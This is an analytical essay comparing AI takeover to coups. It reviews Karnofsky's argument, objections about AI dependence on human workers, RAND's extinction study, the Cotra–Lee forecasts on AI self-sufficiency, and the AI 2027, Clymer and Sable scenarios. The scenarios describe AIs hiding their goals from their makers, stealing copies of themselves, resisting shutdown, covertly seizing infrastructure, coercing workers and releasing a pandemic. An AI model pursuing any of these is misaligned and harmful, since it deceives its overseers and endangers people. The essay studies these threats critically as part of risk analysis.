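In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of work on AI risk, argued in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than humans. He set aside why AI systems would want to do this, assumed that they would and that they would work together, and asked whether they would win.

Karnofsky starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He supposed that around 2036 somebody trains the first AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computers that did the training could therefore provide 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so that is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year.

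That is about 6 percent of the world's 5 billion people of working age, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky saw that number as only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one. He compared the result to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the Internet. Most of us would be worried about them even though they had no bodies here.

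Karnofsky agreed that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching computers off, but he expected the AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown, with the help of human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's own machines. From there they could build up their resources until they were stronger than everyone else.

Numbers matter more in Karnofsky's scenario than in a coup, because his AIs use their numbers to gain power-to by earning money and doing research, and don't need to convince officers of anything. His argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever staged a coup. It depends much more on whether hundreds of millions of AIs working remotely could use their work to gain control of physical things before anybody stopped them.

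By 2025, enough data existed to compare his numbers with real ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. For its estimate, Epoch AI compared the amount of text OpenAI's models produced in a day with the amount a person uses while thinking, or would need for the same tasks. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do.

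Karnofsky's own assumption gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware OpenAI used for running its models could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At 10¹⁴ a second, a copy running continuously needs 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so OpenAI could have run about 1.2 million copies. Reaching Karnofsky's 300 million would take eight doublings. OpenAI's spending on computing had roughly doubled in the previous year, and at one doubling a year its capacity would reach that level in 2033. More efficient software would bring the date forward, and slower investment would push it back.

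The order of events has turned out differently, though. Karnofsky imagined one system that could suddenly do everything a remote worker does, but AI became very good at some jobs, such as programming, well before others, and companies used it for each job as it became useful. Karnofsky also had to assume that AIs would coordinate against people's wishes, and about 1,200 agents have now done so on a small scale. The step from computers to the physical world is the part of his argument that has changed least.

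### The objection that AI would destroy its own supplies

Lee thinks such arguments fail at this step. In his 2023 essay he argues that controlling the world takes labour, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these physical resources. When the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, he could not build one himself and had to get a letter to President Roosevelt. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs.

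An AI would also depend on people's daily work to keep running. Lee argues that if everyone who worked for Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the Internet would soon stop, along with any AI that ran on it. Robots could not take over the repairs, because few if any could mend a power line or replace a failed server, and people have to repair the robots too. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the AI boom relies on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and other technicians.

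An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies this reasoning to the most extreme picture of takeover. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The essay replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations. The chips that AI uses last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the knowledge behind that supply chain exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

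The essay then answers four objections:

- *The AI could work out how to do all this by itself.* Perhaps, but it couldn't be sure without trying, and it would be staking its whole future on skills it had never tested.
- *It could test the skills beforehand.* People would find it much easier to notice an AI manufacturing chips or running its own power grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals.
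- *It could force or persuade the experts to help.* It would need all of the relevant experts, who are spread around the world, and this is much harder than winning over a few people of its choice.
- *It might not care whether it survived.* Then it probably has no long-term goals, and without those it has much less reason to seize power in the first place.

The answer about testing is the most useful in practice because it shows what to watch for. The answer about survival is weaker because some people commit murder-suicide, as the essay acknowledges, and an AI that didn't mind dying could do enormous harm without gaining anything by it.

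A reader of the essay complained that it never looked at the problem from the AI's side. The AI clearly needs people for some time, the reader wrote, and the interesting question is how long. An AI would not have to keep the whole modern economy going. With everyone dead, almost all demand for electricity would disappear, and solar panels and spare chips would be everywhere. A small number of copies with a few clumsy robots might keep running on these leftovers while they slowly learned to make replacements.

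Chips might last longer under those conditions than the essay suggests. If half of the surviving chips failed every four years, for example, a stock of 100 million would still contain a million after about 27 years. Electricity would be the more urgent problem. A power grid with no staff would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would need working robots in the right places before then. A plan like this might succeed, but only an AI with very little to lose would choose it over waiting.

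So the objection works well against a sudden attack that kills everyone, at least for now. It is much weaker against an AI that disables armies and governments but leaves the power stations and their staff alone. It doesn't apply to an AI that coerces a government, since the workers would keep going to work. However, disabling an army can conflict with keeping the power stations running. Cutting off a country's telephones and banks to stop its army would also stop the engineers the AI depends on.

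### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's May 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about survival. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

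The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and found that humanity would be very hard to wipe out because there are so many of us in so many places. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. They could not rule out extinction by disease or climate change, but judged that it would be immensely difficult and could happen only if "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", as The Sociable quotes the report.

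According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed, and without any one of them it would fail:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and keep its actions hidden for long enough.
4. It would have to carry on without human support, because the survivors of the first disaster would still be there after society had begun to collapse.

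Extinction is a much harder goal than takeover. The Dutch army surrendered after the country had lost about one person in 9,000, and an AI that controlled the survivors could take its time over its other goals. RAND's results therefore offer no reassurance about an AI that aims to coerce or disable a state. Such an AI would not need to want extinction, and might not need to be able to survive without people. It would still need physical control and probably some human help, as coup-makers do.

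### When AI could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra has turned RAND's fourth requirement into something people can forecast. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine its own raw materials, make its own chips, and repair whatever broke.

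An AI needs more than intelligence to be self-sufficient. As Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, an AI might be able to run a power station by controlling robots remotely, but if people still did that work by hand, the robots wouldn't be there when it needed them. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. An AI would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone, but she thinks it could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

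Later in 2026 she and Lee debated how soon it might happen. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree by decades:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Median of 50 years |
| Chance of an early or late date | Could be well before 10 years | Under 10 percent within 20 years, and 10 to 20 percent that it never happens |
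| Main obstacle for robots | Their brains | Their hands, durability and repair costs |
| People needed alongside millions of robots | Plausibly only thousands | Far more, perhaps tens of millions |

Much of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks they mainly lack intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can heal after a cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow wears out every week isn't useful, however intelligent it is. Lee also cites the small delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier, which he expected to see everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

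Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that future AI may be so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's example probably overstates how long a capable AI would take, because people learn slowly and can't copy what they learn into a million colleagues.

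Cotra also thinks very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots and develop some entirely new technology, perhaps borrowed from biology, that can reproduce itself. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he expects it would take decades.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence helps to explain why AI could become dangerous well before it can sustain itself. Cotra calls AI *adequate* in a sector if work there could continue without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when people only get in the way. She thinks AI is already very close to adequacy in AI research, and might reach parity in about two more years and supremacy a year after that. Producing chips and electricity without people would come later, since it takes machines in the right places as well as intelligence. For a time, then, AI might do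 nearly all AI research while still depending on people for electricity.

### How fast robots could replace the workers

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, published by Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, and at that pace it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

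They also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, and current gear production would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

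Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that keeps AI running. If that is right, these numbers fit a transition that takes years, not months. The size of the robot fleet also depends heavily on durability, as Lee points out. At 3 million robots a year, the fleet can never exceed 6 million if each robot lasts two years, but it can reach 30 million if each lasts ten. Fewer robots than people might be needed, however, because a robot can work through the night and specialised machines could do many of the jobs better than humanoids.

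Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and leave out robots that build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, which would make it 32 times as large after five years. But this estimate applies to an economy that already runs without people, and Lee doubts that one will emerge for decades.

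### Why dependence on workers brings back compliance

Until machines can do all the necessary work, an AI that had seized power would need electricians, miners and chip engineers to keep working for it, though it might not need officers to back it or citizens to accept its right to rule. Workers like these helped to bring down Kapp, and an AI would depend even more than he did on the electricity they supply.

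How serious this problem is depends heavily on how many workers the AI needs. Cotra says that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important for takeover scenarios. Suppose one overseer can keep 20 unwilling workers at their jobs. Controlling 5,000 workers would then take 250 overseers, whom an AI might be able to bribe or replace with robots. Controlling 20 million would take something very much like a state, with a million overseers and, if these were human, someone to make sure they obeyed too.

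Lee's estimate is high partly because the work is scattered. If 50 million people did it today and machines took over 99 percent of it, simple division would leave work for 500,000, but the remaining tasks can't all be brought to one place. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there when a machine fails. An AI could guard a few thousand workers in a single compound much more easily than people at every mine and along every power line.

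Human workers might not need much skill. Cotra suggests that people wearing cameras and earpieces could do physical jobs under an AI's direction, without the training those jobs now require. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous robot factories. Lee agrees that an AI with willing workers could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he doesn't think people would put up with it. Unskilled workers would be easier to replace than specialists, so a strike by a few of them would achieve less.

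The AI's best chance might be that people have their own reasons to keep working. An electrician repairs the grid because homes and hospitals need it, and data centres on the same grid benefit whether or not the electrician wants them to. Many officials and utility workers in occupied countries have kept services running for similar reasons, without being loyal to the occupier. But the workers an AI depends on could refuse much more selectively than the strikers in Berlin did. Large data centres are easy to find, and a crew might be able to disconnect one while leaving a hospital's power on. To prevent that, the AI would have to control the crew or threaten the hospital.

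Workers who knew about the AI's plans would also have a reason to act early. Every new robot would make them easier to replace, so a strike that could stop the AI this year might only inconvenience it five years from now. They would have little to gain by helping it win, like the officers who expect a victorious plotter to discard them. An AI in this position would do better to hide its intentions, or to credibly offer the workers a good future, until it no longer needed them.

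## Published takeover scenarios tested against the analogy

Three takeover stories from 2025 describe how an AI might keep people working until it no longer needed them. In one, the AI considers a coup and decides against it.

### The three stories

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote the essay on the conquistadors, and four co-authors imagine an American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 the company's researchers suspect its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. The new model becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and persuades the armed forces to automate. In 2029 it makes peace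 with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense. By mid-2030 robots can do all the work, and a joint successor to the two AIs kills everyone.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025 with AI models that can operate a computer. A company then uses loops of self-improvement to train a far more powerful model, U3, which soon automates the company's research and development. Some people worry about U3's goals and its thoughts, which nobody can read, but competition between companies and between countries is so intense that those in charge mostly ignore these concerns. U3 secretly develops its own goals while appearing cooperative, becomes superintelligent and covertly gains control of its makers' infrastructure.

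The third story takes up one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story follows an AI called Sable that tricks its makers into training its plans into later versions. It steals a copy of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and sabotages rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on its medical advice. Robots replace the dead, and about three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable becomes a superintelligence with no further use for people.

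The table's answers for U3 cover its capture of the company, the part of Clymer's story that is easiest to compare to a coup.

| | Agent-5 | U3 | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Its company, then the advice that leaders rely on, then the armed forces | Its makers' infrastructure | Its makers' next model, then most of the world's AI chips |
| Who must obey, and why | Officials and officers, who obey their usual superiors, who in turn follow its advice | Company staff, who think it is cooperative and fear falling behind | Nobody knowingly, though patients follow its medical advice to stay alive |
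| Whether it claims authority | No, it only advises | No, it hides its control | No, it stays hidden |
| Which humans help, and what they know | Leaders, investors and factory workers, who don't know its aims | Its developers, who don't know its aims | People it pays, befriends or deceives, most of whom don't know the plan |
| What machines already do | Nearly all AI research, and later most weapons and factory work | The company's research and development | Some office and factory work, and many more jobs after the pandemic |
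| How it keeps running | On human labour, then on a robot economy | On its makers' infrastructure | On human labour, then on robots |
| Time for the step least like a coup | About 18 months to make human labour unnecessary | About two years for the whole story | About two and a half years from the outbreak to superintelligence |

None of the three AIs announces that it has taken power, which coup-makers try to do within hours.

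### Agent-5 and the coup it declines

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 concludes in December 2027 that it "could plausibly launch an overt coup right now", since there is enough turmoil for a pretext. It holds back because people could probably still switch it off, and instead works within the political system and mostly follows the rules. The record of coups supports this choice, since plotters with a lot to lose wait until their chances are good.

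The way Agent-5 gets obedience also fits the record. Soldiers still obey their generals and officials still obey their ministers, while the generals and ministers take Agent-5's advice, so nobody has to decide whether to obey a machine. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, because a typical lobbyist has to compete with other lobbyists. Agent-5 has no competitor of similar quality, and almost everyone with access to it talks to it for hours every day. A minister who also consulted an independent AI would be much harder to steer.

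The arms race is the best-constructed part of the story. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each side builds weapons in response, so both warnings come true. An American officer who checked Agent-5's warning would find real Chinese weapons, whereas soldiers in Seoul in 2024 who may have been expecting North Koreans found politicians and citizens at the National Assembly.

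But no coup has ever made a country's workforce unnecessary. In the scenario, doing so takes from mid-2028 to late 2029. Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and special glasses as they build robot factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. That is at least four times the humanoid output that Denain and Rivière thought clearly possible by the end of 2030, two years later. However, not all of these robots would be humanoid, and a superintelligence would be designing them.

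During those 18 months the workers could still refuse, but they don't, because the pay is extraordinary and they see no reason to. An American presidential election is also due in November 2028, which would give anyone with doubts a lawful way to find allies. In the story, Agent-5 manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. We can't learn from coups whether voters would really be so content, since coup-makers rarely have that much to give away.

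The killing in mid-2030 is the only step that is over within hours, and it comes last, after people have lost any means of resisting. It is therefore not evidence that an AI could *gain* power as quickly as a coup does.

### U3 and the company that keeps going

Like a coup-maker, U3 is an insider that already does much of the organisation's work, so it can take control of a functioning company without having to build one. Because it hides its control, its makers never get a chance to choose sides.

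The coup analogy fits less well in explaining why U3's makers fail to stop it. Officers in a coup are unsure what the others will do, and a broadcast can settle their doubts. But even if all the worried people in Clymer's story agreed that U3 was dangerous, their company would still lose ground to its competitors by stopping.

The same thing happens in *AI 2027*, where a whistleblower gives the researchers' warning about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The danger becomes common knowledge, but the committee votes to carry on anyway. When the Chinese leader later offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?"

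In game theory, a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, so publicity can be enough to solve the problem. The race to build AI may instead be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer that everyone stopped. Stopping the race would then require an agreement that each side can enforce, and the history of coups would make it look easier to stop than it is.

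Clymer's scenario goes from models that can use a computer to a takeover in about two years. Its forecast that AI would automate research has held up well, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. Coups offer no evidence about how quickly U3, the AI in the scenario, could improve itself, or whether it could then secretly control its makers' computers. Even with that control, U3 would be a long way from controlling a country. Its makers could still cut the power if they found out, and officials elsewhere would have no reason to take orders from it.

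### Sable and the pandemic

Sable never tries to overthrow a government. In the months after its release, it befriends lonely people, pays others to act for it, and gives tools to criminal groups. This looks like covert sponsorship, except that Sable doesn't want to install a president. It therefore avoids most of the trouble the CIA had with its proxies. Nobody needs to know the whole plan, and no helper gains enough power to turn against Sable.

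Sable gains power mainly through the pandemic it causes, which makes Pizarro's conquest of Peru a better precedent than any coup. Pizarro also found a society that an epidemic had thrown into chaos, although he hadn't planned it. Sable gains even more from the chaos than he did. Before the outbreak, it runs secretly on about 2,000 stolen or diverted chips. Afterwards, people devote every such chip in the world to running a version of it, because it can design a treatment for each patient. Coup leaders often declare an emergency to justify taking power, but people give Sable power voluntarily because of the emergency it caused.

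Sable then has to keep the world's infrastructure working while the people who run it are dying. According to SuperSummary, a tenth of the world's population is dead after six months. Suppose a power station depends on ten specialists, each with a 90 percent chance of surviving. About two-thirds of such teams would lose at least one member (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent). In the story Sable can choose whom to save, which would help if it knew exactly which people mattered. Coups offer no comparable test, because coup-makers want the staff alive and at work. This stage lasts about two and a half years, until Sable becomes a superintelligence and then develops molecular machines in about a week. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies in this last stage speculative, but also their best guess about what physics allows.

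Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that nobody in the story ever suspects an AI, even though the plague lasts for years. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's attacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this especially implausible in a world where AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that Sable leaves unsolved to avoid attention. In reality, people had learned to suspect AI agents by late 2026, but OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after other agents had set off an alarm. Kraus is probably right that somebody would suspect Sable, though perhaps not in time.

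Discovery might also matter less after the outbreak, because a patient who learned the truth would still need the treatment. But that need would keep patients obedient only while they trusted the treatment to save them, and in the story the disease comes back. Patients who saw that Sable would let them die would have nothing to lose by fighting it, like officers who expect a victorious plotter to shoot them anyway.

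### What the authors have revised or defended

*AI 2027* gained a note in November 2025 explaining that its authors don't know exactly when AI will match human abilities across the board. The year 2027 was their single most likely date at publication, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland in the footnotes. A later date wouldn't change whom the AI has to persuade, but it would give companies and armies more time to automate, leaving fewer people in a position to refuse.

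Kokotajlo has also conceded a flaw in the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which people decide to slow down. In comments on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), he says that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when they shut it down. He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. This makes Agent-5's fear of the off switch in the race ending somewhat less reassuring, since an AI that expects a shutdown has a reason to prepare for one.

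Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story by presenting only its ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and that much faster ones are plausible. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that the plot is one arbitrary route among many to the same end. They compare this to playing the chess program Stockfish, where you can foresee that you will lose without foreseeing its moves.

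This is a reasonable defence against an objection to one detail of the plot, but it also means the plot can't be evidence for the ending. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and vague theory where readers would expect evidence. The chess comparison doesn't supply that evidence. We can predict a loss to Stockfish because chess programs have beaten the best human players for many years, and both sides start with the same pieces. A newly escaped AI has no such record and starts with far fewer resources than its human opponents.

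The book also makes coordination easier for Sable than it might be in reality. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of the 200,000 chips as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories" than 200,000 people talking. The makers of a video version replaced these with many separate copies that reason in words, so that Sable would be more like current systems. Separate copies would have to find out what the others were doing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and people could read some of their messages.

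### Several AIs competing for power

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. One of them, Elaris Labs, has an AI called Elara-3 that really is on humanity's side. When OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect Agent-4, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with China's leading AI, later called Deep-2. The American president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. On 5 November 2027, Agent-4 releases itself on the Internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments start using it, and within weeks many of them let it aim their drones and missiles. It also secretly breaks into other governments' weapons.

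This resembles a coup much more than the race ending of *AI 2027* does, because Agent-4 has to win supporters who know it exists and could refuse. It appeals to governments that fear American domination, as Cortés appealed to the Tlaxcalans, who saw him as a way to beat the Aztecs. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already drawn that comparison in a footnote about officials who worry that a rogue AI might ally with America's enemies. The United States responds as foreign powers sometimes do to coups, threatening to expel the diplomats of any country that harbours Agent-4 and offering 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections.

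The scenario's weakest point is how quickly governments hand over their weapons. Agent-4 has about a month between its release and the first major attack, an Iranian drone strike on an Elaris data centre on 4 December. In that time, several governments would have to test a foreign AI that the United States had publicly called dangerous, connect it to their weapons and overcome their own officers' objections. Kokotajlo finds the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but says that similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises the group runs. That may be partly because players in such an exercise can hand over an army just by saying so.

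Even with these weapons, the two rogue AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They bargain with Elara-3 instead, and the three AIs divide the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

The deal strongly favors the rogue AIs. Fighting would give them a 10 percent chance of everything, or 10 percent of the universe on average, while the deal gives them 75 percent. The United States would give up a 90 percent chance of everything for a certain 25 percent, which makes sense only if it cares far more about avoiding a catastrophic war than about owning distant galaxies. That may well be true, but no government has ever offered three-quarters of its country to coup plotters who would probably lose.

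The settlement also depends on the AIs' ability to build their own enforcer, which rival officers can't do. At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 trust each other because neither can win alone. Later the three AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and within about a year it is running on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs aren't entirely sure they can build an enforcer that is certain to keep their bargain, but if that is possible, a divided group of AIs could be much harder to split than a divided army.

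*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* discusses a way people might exploit differences between AIs' goals. They could play the AIs off against each other by rewarding those that betray the others and cooperate with humans. Kraus is hopeful about something similar, because there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and they wouldn't need to be perfectly aligned to resist it. The 2026 scenario gives this hope only some support. Elara-3 helps the United States, but the two AIs with alien goals find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people.

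Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rivalry changes much. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they guess that one AI will cross some important threshold first, and compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 13 percent of its starting size after 100 rounds, but if each produces 1.02, it grows more than sevenfold. They add that several AIs could carry out the later stages of the plot as well as one. This is plausible once the AIs have agreed on a plan, but the 2026 scenario is mostly about the period before that, when people can still influence which side each AI takes. Companies were also close together at the start of 2026, so the assumption of a single leader already needed defending.

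### Mistakes in reading the scenarios

A story in which an AI overcomes every obstacle can mislead in the same way as a list of successful coups. Suppose a plan has eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working. The chance that all eight work is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, even though no single step looks doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Sable can try another route when one fails. If half of all failures expose the AI and it can retry after the rest, its chance at each step rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89 percent, and its chance of finishing the plan to about 39 percent. The result depends heavily on how often failure leads to discovery, which we can't learn from a story about success. For the same reason, we can't apply the success rate of launched coups, about one half, to an AI's plan. The AI Futures Project deserves some credit for also publishing endings in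 which the AI doesn't take over the world.

Readers can also mistake control of buildings or networks for control of the people who use them, as Kapp did in Berlin. U3's control of its makers' infrastructure would give it a great deal of computing power but would not make soldiers obey it. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 has hidden access to the military software of many countries and still puts its chance of success at one in ten, partly because it depends on turning people against each other.

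A reader who knows that coup-makers need people to obey them might make the opposite mistake and assume that an AI without followers is harmless. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery, while it waits until it no longer needs them. Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no movement behind it and seeks none. The engineers who keep its electricity on don't refuse to serve it, as millions of Germans refused to serve Kapp in 1920, because they don't know that there is anything to refuse.
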